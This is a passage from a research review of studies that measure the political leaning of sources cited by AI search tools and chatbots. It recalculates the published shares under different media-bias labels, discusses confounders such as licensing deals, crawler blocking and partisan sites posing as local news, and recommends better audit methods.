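| ChatGPT | -0.63 | 0.00 |
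| Gemini | -0.73 | 0.00 |
| Copilot Search | -0.97 | -0.20 |
| Google AI Mode | -1.02 | -0.70 |
| Bing (ordinary search) | -1.18 | -0.70 |
| Perplexity | -1.20 | -0.20 |
| Grok | -1.25 | -2.40 |

Every mean is left of zero but within the band from -1.9 to +1.9 that Media Bias/Fact Check calls Least Biased. Zhang and colleagues write that all the medians are also below zero, but the values they report for ChatGPT and Gemini are 0.00.

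All six AI systems were to the left of ordinary Google, but only Perplexity and Grok were to the left of Bing, and only slightly. The evidence that AI search is more left-leaning than traditional search therefore comes mostly from the comparison with Google.

Grok's median score was -2.40, in the Left-Center category, so at least half of its rated citations went to sources at that score or further left. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with public claims that Grok is balanced. However, 82% of Grok's answers cited no websites, so the median describes only the minority that did. The researchers also call Grok the least neutral system because only 16% of its answers had an average score of zero. This test is strict, since an answer whose sources averaged -0.2 would fail it.

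The averages include sources other than news outlets. Wikipedia alone made up nearly a third of all rated citations and 41% of Gemini's. A system's average could therefore move if it cited Wikipedia more or less often, even if its choice of news outlets stayed the same.

For news, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured Reuters and the Associated Press more than Google and Bing did. Yang had found the same preference in OpenAI's older models a few months earlier, so it persisted through at least one change of model.

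### Google's AI Overviews

Google also puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on its ordinary results page. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared the sources of these summaries with the ordinary results for the same search. It cites a Pew analysis in which American users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The summary's sources therefore matter even when better or more varied ones appear on the same page.

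The researchers ran 11,372 real English-language queries from public collections as if from seven countries in 2024 and from 243 countries and territories in 2025, collecting about 2.8 million search results. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's categories, combining Right with Right-Center, Left with Left-Center, and Least Biased with Pro-Science, a label for science-based sites. For each search that returned both kinds of result, they calculated the share of rated domains in each group.

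AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources and significantly more right-leaning and centre sources than the ordinary results did. They also cited more low-credibility sources.

Comparing two sets of links for the same search is a strong design because it holds the question, country and date constant. The political labels are the weak point because they covered only 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. The queries were also mostly about subjects such as technology, general knowledge, business and lifestyle. If an AI Overview about vitamins cites a science site where the ordinary results include a left-leaning magazine, the centre share rises and the left share falls, but the change is weak evidence about political news.

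This result and that of Zhang and colleagues point in opposite directions. AI Mode was to the left of ordinary Google, while AI Overviews were to its right. Both studies used ratings from the same organisation, but they used different queries and countries, and one averaged scores while the other compared the sizes of categories. A finding about one of Google's AI products may therefore not apply to another.

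### A rightward tilt in Iceland

Apart from Yang's, the clearest result from audience data comes from Iceland. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* examined a university service that answers questions about the European Union, before the country's 29 August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate, and the service answered them using web search and Google's Gemini models.

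The researchers scored each Icelandic news outlet using the 2024 national survey of media use. An outlet's skew is the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, compared with the population as a whole. They then averaged the skews, counting each outlet once for every time the service cited it. For example, if the service cited one outlet with a skew of +0.30 a hundred times and another with a skew of -0.10 fifty times, the average would be (30 - 5) ÷ 150, or about +0.17.

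The 153 references to outlets in the survey averaged +0.17, while the population was close to zero. Some 57% of those references went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and this rightward tilt appeared in every category of question. The average cited outlet matched the population on a second scale, from nationalist to internationalist, which is arguably more relevant to a vote about the European Union.

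The service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. It drew heavily on Útvarp Saga, an outlet with a right-leaning and nationalist audience, and expert reviewers flagged its pages as unsuitable more often than any other outlet's.

The tilt then disappeared in an experiment on the same questions. The experiment used Gemini 3 Pro, the same search tool and nearly the same instructions, but required the model to return its sources as a structured list instead of writing them into its answer. The average skew was -0.01, and RÚV received 50 citations compared with 10 for Útvarp Saga. Removing a list of trusted websites from the instructions did not change the skew, although it reduced the share of citations going to those websites from 21% to 12%.

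Apart from the format of the sources, the only known difference between the two runs was that they were a few days apart. The researchers conclude that citations depend on the whole configuration, not only on the model and its instructions. A leaning measured through a developer's interface may therefore differ from what users of the public product see.

### What newer systems cite

Recent election studies show how much current systems differ in their choice of sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), researchers at the Free Systems newsletter asked five leading models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race per day.

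Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls.

These patterns began with the models' search queries. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions.

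The most-cited news outlet also differed by model: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Under Yang's cut-offs, PBS is left-leaning and the other three are centre. Scores for news outlets would not cover much of what GPT showed voters, since over 40% of its citations were to campaign and government sites.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers an even larger collection, with 151,872 answers and 1,571,181 citations from seven AI products on 63 closely fought races. Accuracy differed substantially between products and between questions in English and Spanish, so a voter's choice of product affects how accurate the answers are as well as which outlets the voter sees.

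### The findings side by side

Newer models have since replaced Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the models audited by Yang, Minici and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. The audit results describe particular systems in 2025 and early 2026. The two election studies tested the systems closest to those people use now.

| Audit | Systems | How it labels sources | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
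| Yang | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, March to May 2025 | DomainDemo audience-based scores | Cut-offs of -0.33 and +0.33 | 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations left-leaning, 0.3% to 1.2% right-leaning |
| Minici and colleagues | GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, May 2025 | Media Bias/Fact Check | Google News | GPT and Claude further right, Gemini slightly further left |
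| Zhang and colleagues | Six AI search engines, including GPT-5 Instant and Grok 3, summer 2025 | Media Bias/Fact Check | Zero, Google and Bing | All means left of zero and of Google; two of the six left of Bing |
| Aral and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, 2024 and 2025 | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ordinary Google results for the same search | Fewer left-leaning sources, more centre and right-leaning ones |
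| *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* | Icelandic service using Gemini, 2026 | Audience skew from a national survey | Icelandic population | +0.17 (right) in the service, -0.01 in the experiment |
| *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* | AI agents choosing from supplied articles, 2026 | Political ratings of publishers | Different descriptions of the user | Citations further right for Republicans and people who distrust the media |
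| Miyazaki and Thompson | Five models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, autumn 2026 | Type of source and name of outlet | One another | Most pairs share less than 10% of their sources |

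## What else could explain a left-leaning result?

In Yang's audit, outlets with left-leaning audiences received between 14.5% and 26.3% of each provider's news citations, and outlets with right-leaning audiences received at most 1.2%. We can conclude from this that the AI systems are biased only if we assume that the labels fit the outlets, that the systems passed over right-leaning articles they could have used, and that a source's politics carries over into the answer.

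The labels are the easiest to check, because Yang published the 20 news outlets that each provider's models cited most. Each provider's top 20 account for 67.3% of news citations for OpenAI, 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity.

### Changing the labels

CNN, the New York Times and the Guardian all count as centre in the audit. Other researchers label them differently. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models a list of ten outlets to draw on and counted CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post as left-leaning. Those three received most of the citations, so the paper concluded that models prefer left-leaning sources. (The evidence on Gemini is thin, since 99.4% of its attributions went to sources outside the list.)

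Moving CNN, the New York Times and the Guardian from centre to left changes little in Yang's audit. Neither CNN nor the New York Times is among the 20 outlets that OpenAI's or Google's models cited most, and the Guardian received only 0.6% of OpenAI's news citations. The Associated Press matters far more because it received 12.2% of OpenAI's news citations, and AllSides had moved it to Left by 2025.

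The table below shows the shares recalculated in two steps. The middle column uses AllSides' recent left-of-centre labels for the Associated Press, CBS News and CNN. The last column also reclassifies the New York Times, which Ad Fontes Media rates as skewing left, and the Guardian, a left-of-centre British newspaper.

| Provider | Yang's labels (left / centre / right) | Associated Press, CBS News and CNN moved left | New York Times and Guardian moved too |
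|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5 / 85.2 / 0.3 | 26.7 / 73.0 / 0.3 | 27.3 / 72.4 / 0.3 |
| Google | 26.3 / 72.8 / 0.8 | 30.3 / 68.8 / 0.8 | 30.3 / 68.8 / 0.8 |
| Perplexity | 23.6 / 75.2 / 1.2 | 27.3 / 71.5 / 1.2 | 29.0 / 69.8 / 1.2 |

(The relabelled figures are original calculations, not Yang's. They move only outlets in the top 20, so a full relabelling would change the shares further.)

Rater-based labels therefore make the systems look more left-leaning. They also narrow the gaps between providers. OpenAI's models had by far the smallest left-leaning share in the audit, but with the new labels their share is close to Perplexity's. Nearly all of that change comes from one news agency, which AllSides used to rate Center. Axios and *Time* supply another 10.6% of OpenAI's news citations, so rating those two as left-leaning too would raise its share to 37.9%.

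The right-leaning share is just as sensitive to how outlets are rated. Media Bias/Fact Check gives economic views a weight of 35%, and a rater who emphasised economics in this way might put the Financial Times, a business newspaper, right of centre. OpenAI's right-leaning share would then rise from 0.3% to 7.3%. The audience scores also place the Daily Mail, a conservative British tabloid, in the centre, though it received at most 0.9% of Google's news citations.

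Yang bases the description "pronounced liberal bias" partly on the fact that left-leaning and centre sources together make up over 98% of news citations. But grouping the centre with right-leaning sources instead also gives a large majority, 85.5% of OpenAI's news citations.

### Left-leaning outlets from abroad

Several of the outlets that count as left-leaning are foreign. *El País* supplied 2.5% of OpenAI's news citations, the French newspaper *Le Monde* 0.8% and RBC, a Russian business news site, 0.6%. Together they supplied 3.9 of the 14.5 percentage points that came from left-leaning outlets, or 27%. Their scores reflect the few American voters who share their links, so the scores are poor evidence of where these outlets stand politically in Spain, France or Russia.

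| Provider | Left-leaning share | From foreign outlets in the top 20 | From American outlets in the top 20 | From all other outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5 | 3.9 (*El País*, *Le Monde*, RBC) | 2.2 (*The Atlantic*, Know Your Meme) | 8.4 |
| Google | 26.3 | 4.6 (Al Jazeera, Sina, *The Hindu*) | 1.0 (PBS) | 20.7 |
| Perplexity | 23.6 | 2.8 (Sina, RBC) | 0.8 (PBS) | 20.0 |

(These too are original calculations, from the percentages and labels that Yang reports.)

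Across all three lists, the only left-leaning American outlets that regularly cover politics are *The Atlantic* and PBS. This excludes Know Your Meme, a site about internet jokes.

Removing *El País*, *Le Monde* and RBC from the data would lower OpenAI's left-leaning share from 14.5% to 11.0%. That overstates the drop, because many of the foreign outlets its models cite count as centre. Also removing the centre-rated foreign outlets in the top 20, except Reuters, gives a left-leaning share of about 13%. Foreign outlets therefore account for much of the top of the left-leaning list, but they don't explain why there are so many more left-leaning citations than right-leaning ones.

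Most of Google's and Perplexity's left-leaning citations went to outlets outside the top 20, and the published lists don't identify most of these outlets. If they are largely foreign, interpreting the result in terms of American politics would be badly wrong. The left-leaning share was about ten points higher for users in Mexico and Russia than for Americans, which is some evidence that they are. Yang could settle the question by separating American outlets from the rest.

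### What could the systems have cited?

Suppose that an AI system answers questions about a trade bill with 24 left-leaning citations, 75 centre ones and one right-leaning one. The ratio of 24 to 1 looks damning. But if the articles it could have used were 20% left-leaning, 76% centre and 4% right-leaning, they were already 5 to 1. A fairer measure divides one ratio by the other:

Selection ratio = (left citations ÷ right citations) ÷ (left articles available ÷ right articles available)

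The left-to-right ratio was 24 to 1 among the selected articles and 5 to 1 among those available, so the selection ratio is 24 ÷ 5, or 4.8. The system still favours left-leaning articles, but by much less than the raw ratio suggests. If the available articles had also been 24 to 1, the selection ratio would be 1, indicating no preference.

A system's comparison pool is the set of articles available to it, and researchers can build one in several ways. Minici and colleagues, like Aral and colleagues, used the results of an ordinary search for the same topic or question. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar design, in which journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots and the largest search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. Researchers can use this kind of pool to see whether AI differs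 from search, but they will miss any lean the two share.

Miyazaki and Thompson tracked each model as it wrote a search, received a list of pages, read some of them and cited a few. Comparing the cited pages with the returned ones isolates how the model selects from the list, but it would miss bias in the search itself. A model that looks up a candidate's record on "voter suppression" will probably get different outlets from one that looks up "election integrity", and may then choose fairly from a politically skewed list.

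Yang's data have no comparison pool, so several ordinary explanations remain open.

### Quality, access and licensing

AI companies have good reason to steer their systems towards reliable sources. If right-leaning outlets tend to get lower quality ratings, a system that ignores politics but selects for quality will cite fewer of them. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and 80% of the left-leaning ones and 20% of the right-leaning ones come from outlets above the quality threshold. A system that picks at random from the articles above the threshold will cite, on average, four left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one.

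Yang's lists show little about how quality and leaning are related. Every left-leaning outlet with a quality rating is classed as high-quality, and the three low-quality outlets (Indiatimes, the Chinese portal Sohu and the Daily Mail) are all classed as centre. No right-leaning outlet appears on any list, so the lists don't allow the most important comparison, between the quality of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Researchers could make that comparison by correlating quality and leaning scores across all rated outlets, including those the systems never cited.

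The differences between providers don't fit the quality explanation very well. If selecting for quality pushed systems to the left, providers that cited more high-quality news should also have cited more left-leaning news. After Yang's adjustments, Google's models cited 4.0 percentage points more left-leaning news than Perplexity's but 5.0 points less high-quality news. OpenAI's cited 2.8 points less left-leaning news than Perplexity's but 2.3 points more high-quality news. But three providers are too few to prove much, and quality could still explain why right-leaning outlets are so rare, even if it doesn't explain the split between left and centre.

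The defence that a left-leaning result comes from selecting for quality also depends on whether the quality ratings are fair. Yang's ratings come from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and fact-checkers, among others. Someone who thinks those organisations are unfair to conservative outlets will consider selection based on their ratings biased.

Citations also depend on which sites AI companies can access. Publishers can ask the companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, to stay away, or they can block them. The New York Times, which has been suing OpenAI over copyright since December 2023, ranks fifth among Perplexity's news sources with 1.7% of citations. It is missing from OpenAI's top 20, where the last outlet has 0.4%. The dispute is a likelier reason for this gap than the newspaper's politics. If large mainstream newspapers refuse crawlers more often than small partisan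 sites do, audits will find fewer mainstream citations than they otherwise would.

Licensing deals have the opposite effect, giving a system reliable access to an outlet and perhaps a reason to feature it. Before the audit began, OpenAI had announced agreements with the publishers of the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios, *Time*, *El País*, the Spanish sports newspaper *AS*, *The Atlantic*, *Le Monde* and the Guardian. By another calculation made for this report, these nine outlets received 37.6% of OpenAI's news citations. *El País*, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde* accounted for 4.8 of the 14.5 percentage points that went to left-leaning outlets, about a third.

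This fits Minici and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o-Mini favoured OpenAI's partners, but a deal doesn't guarantee citations. The Wall Street Journal's owner, News Corp, also had an agreement with OpenAI, yet the Journal is not in OpenAI's top 20 and is unusually common among Perplexity's citations. OpenAI may also have sought deals with outlets that its models would have cited often anyway.

The mix of questions also affects the result, because most of Yang's questions were not about politics. The outlets that distinguish one provider from the others include BioMed Central (a publisher of medical journals), *Pitchfork* (a music magazine) and ReliefWeb (a United Nations service for humanitarian news), all of which count as left-leaning news. A system that cites BioMed Central when answering a medical question therefore increases its left-leaning share.

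### Does the tilt survive the audit's controls?

Yang would reply to the last point that the regression already adjusts for the questions, the number of citations and the proportion that went to news. All three providers still cited more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. Yang argues that such a consistent pattern probably comes from training data, search tools or the goals that companies train their systems to meet.

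The regression has no measure of source quality, article availability, which sites the crawlers could open, or licensing deals. (Yang analyses quality as an outcome, not as a possible cause of the leaning.) Adding these would help, but this kind of regression only explains why some answers have a larger left-leaning share than others. It can't adjust for something that affects every answer equally, such as a shortage of right-leaning articles on the open web. Consistency among providers is therefore weak evidence that the systems themselves are biased, because three unbiased systems drawing on the same lopsided web would also agree.

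Yang accepts that observational data on such complex systems cannot identify the exact causes of the imbalance, which ranges from about 20 to 1 for Perplexity to 48 to 1 for OpenAI. The explanations so far could shrink those ratios considerably, but nobody has shown that they would eliminate the imbalance.

### An experiment with the outlet's name

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, removed the problem of availability by giving the models the articles directly. They collected pairs of 2024 news reports about the same event, one from an outlet AllSides rates as left of centre and one from an outlet on the right. GPT-4o wrote a question that both articles could answer. The researchers gave each model the question and both articles, and asked for an answer with citations. They ran each test twice, reversing the order of the articles, because models can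 favour whichever comes first.

The final dataset has 1,340 pairs of articles from 169 outlets. Human judges checked 50 pairs and found the two articles equally relevant in 94% of them.

The researchers measured each model's preference with an index:

Citation Preference Index = (left citations - right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100%

Zero means no preference, and 100% means that the model cited only left-leaning articles. All five models came out slightly to the left:

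| Model | Index | Left share of citations | Left citations per right citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.15% | 54.6% | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81% | 53.4% | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.69% | 53.3% | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97% | 52.5% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64% | 55.3% | 1.24 |

(The last two columns convert the published index. Dai and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-14B as 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning sources, but an index of 10.64% means 24% more left citations than right ones.)

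Next, the researchers deleted the outlets' names from the articles. The preference shrank substantially but still leaned slightly left. Then they swapped the names within each pair, so that an article from *National Review*, for example, appeared under Vox's name. The preference moved again by about the same amount, and most of it followed the name. If the models had preferred left-leaning writing, they would have kept choosing the same articles.

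Other tests fit this result. GPT-4o correctly identified an article's side 63.6% of the time from its text alone, when guessing would give 50%, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. Six search tools that don't generate text, including a simple keyword method, had index values between -2.8% and +1.6% on the same pairs, and swapping the outlet names affected them much less.

This is the best evidence that language models can add a leftward tilt of their own, but it doesn't establish that the tilt is political. A model may respond to an outlet's reputation for accuracy, its fame and how it appears in the training data, as well as its politics. If the left-leaning outlets in the pairs were better known or more trusted on average, a model that simply preferred familiar or reputable names would produce the same results. Dai and colleagues matched the articles for relevance but not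 the outlets for prestige. Pairing outlets with equal quality ratings and similar audience sizes would help separate these explanations.

Dai and colleagues also told the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased, but the leftward preference grew in nearly all cases. The models may have treated the instruction as a request for more reputable sources, though the researchers didn't test this. Removing the outlets' names works better, but they advise against it because the names help a model avoid unreliable sites.

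If OpenAI's models cited 1.2 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one when they had an equal choice, that preference alone could not produce the 48 to 1 ratio in Yang's audit. The articles available to the model would already have to be 40 to 1 left-leaning. This comparison is rough, because the two studies define left-leaning differently and a real system may apply the same preference when it searches, reads and cites. Applying it three times to a balanced pool would still give only about 1.7 to 1 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2). Most of the imbalance in real citations therefore probably arises before the model chooses between articles, or from how the sources are labelled. However, the models tested date from 2024, and the two larger ones had stronger preferences than smaller ones from the same families, so current systems need their own test.

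### A source's leaning and an answer's slant

A system can cite a left-leaning newspaper for the date of a vote, or quote a conservative website in order to correct it. Neither citation tells us much about how the answer treats either party. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, observes that AI answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite, and warns that readers who follow the links to check an answer may find more polarising material.

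The most direct way to measure slant is to rate the answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, reports a field audit that did this in the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The 160 participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off.

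Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used the memory. ChatGPT never answers a question in exactly the same way twice, so the researchers asked each question twice in each setting to measure how much two answers differ by chance.

With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. An answer with memory and one without it also differed more than two answers without memory did, by an extra 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. ChatGPT made only 2 outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

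The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. An audit of the answers' sources would have missed it. The results are preliminary and concern the effect of personalisation, so they don't show whether ChatGPT leans left overall.

Rating answers can also introduce bias, particularly when AI does the rating. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) reports that a language model labeling news articles associates climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of the article's position. The labels are more trustworthy for comparing articles about the same event. The Princeton design has this advantage because it compares answers to the same question from the same person's account. An overall verdict that a chatbot leans left would depend much more on the judges'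 own assumptions.

Direct ratings of chatbot answers can also support the claim that chatbots are biased. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

Zhang and colleagues had found that Grok's citations had the most left-leaning median of the six AI systems they tested. Anyone who inferred the slant of Grok's answers from its citations would have reached the opposite conclusion from the people who read the answers. However, the two studies used different questions and were about a year apart, so Grok itself may have changed.

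### Partisan sites with no score

An audience-based score requires a history of people sharing links to a site, which new sites lack. A few months before an election, political groups now launch websites that look like local newspapers, and AI systems cite them.

NewsGuard tested seven chatbots in September 2026 with election questions involving 12 such sites, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. These rates don't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard built its prompts around the sites. NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the problem, because it sells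 a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside chatbots.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning sites, the chatbots cited both sides in proportion to what was available. Without a count of those articles, we can't tell whether the chatbots favored left-leaning sites or had more of their articles to cite.

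One of the sites, The Alaska Independent, registered its web address on 30 May 2026. DomainDemo's data end in April 2022, so the site cannot have a score.

A month after NewsGuard's audit, Huo (2026) wrote for NPR, in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that ChatGPT was citing sites of unknown origin that Google's products avoided promoting. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 responses, about half the total. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, presented itself as a source of news about southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about a single Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives.

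An audit like Yang's identifies news outlets from existing lists, so it would probably not count the Beacon as news, let alone as left-leaning. Sites not on those lists go into the unclassified group, which contains 60.1% of all citations in Yang's data. Most of these citations probably have nothing to do with politics, but if just 1% went to partisan sites, that would be about 2,200, roughly seven times the number that went to outlets Yang labelled right-leaning. Those partisan citations could favour either party, so leaving them out could make a system look more or less balanced than it is.

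A model may also cite one of these sites because little else covers the subject, rather than because it prefers the site. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots that cited Kremlin-linked websites, found that such citations can reflect "data voids", subjects on which little credible information exists. A House race that local newspapers barely cover is likely to be one. If the campaign's imitation newspaper has the only detailed article on a candidate's housing policy, a system that looks for relevant text will find it.

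### What a source audit should report

An audit should report its results under several sets of labels, including at least one based on audiences and one based on raters. For OpenAI's models, it would report a left-leaning share of 14.5%, which rises to 26.7% if the Associated Press is counted as left-leaning. Readers could then see that the difference comes from one agency, and that there is a shortage of right-leaning sources under both sets of labels. Audits should also total American and foreign outlets separately, because the scores mean different things for each.

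Auditors should also test different cut-offs, since a narrower centre would put outlets such as CNN on the left. If they publish the score and number of citations for every domain, readers can try other cut-offs or compare averages without using categories.

Every share also needs a comparison pool. Ideally, this would include every page the system's searches returned, plus the results of an independent search for the same question on the same day. The system's search results show how the model selected from the pages it found, and the independent results show whether its own searches had narrowed the selection. Auditors should record which outlets in the pool block the company's crawlers and which have licensing deals with it. They should also compare outlets with similar quality ratings.

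The results should include unscored citations. If 100 news citations include 15 left-leaning, 60 centre, 5 right-leaning and 20 unscored ones, leaving out the unscored ones gives a left-leaning share of 18.8%, but the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 35%. The most frequently cited unscored sites are worth checking by hand, especially before an election, because a person would learn more from a few minutes reading a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon than from a score.

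Finally, someone has to read a sample of the cited articles. Raters who can't see the outlet's name could judge 200 randomly chosen articles cited by each system, which would estimate the proportion that favour one party to within about seven percentage points. They should also read the passage of the answer that cites each article. This would identify neutral reports from left-leaning outlets, partisan columns from centrist ones, and articles that the system cites only to dispute.
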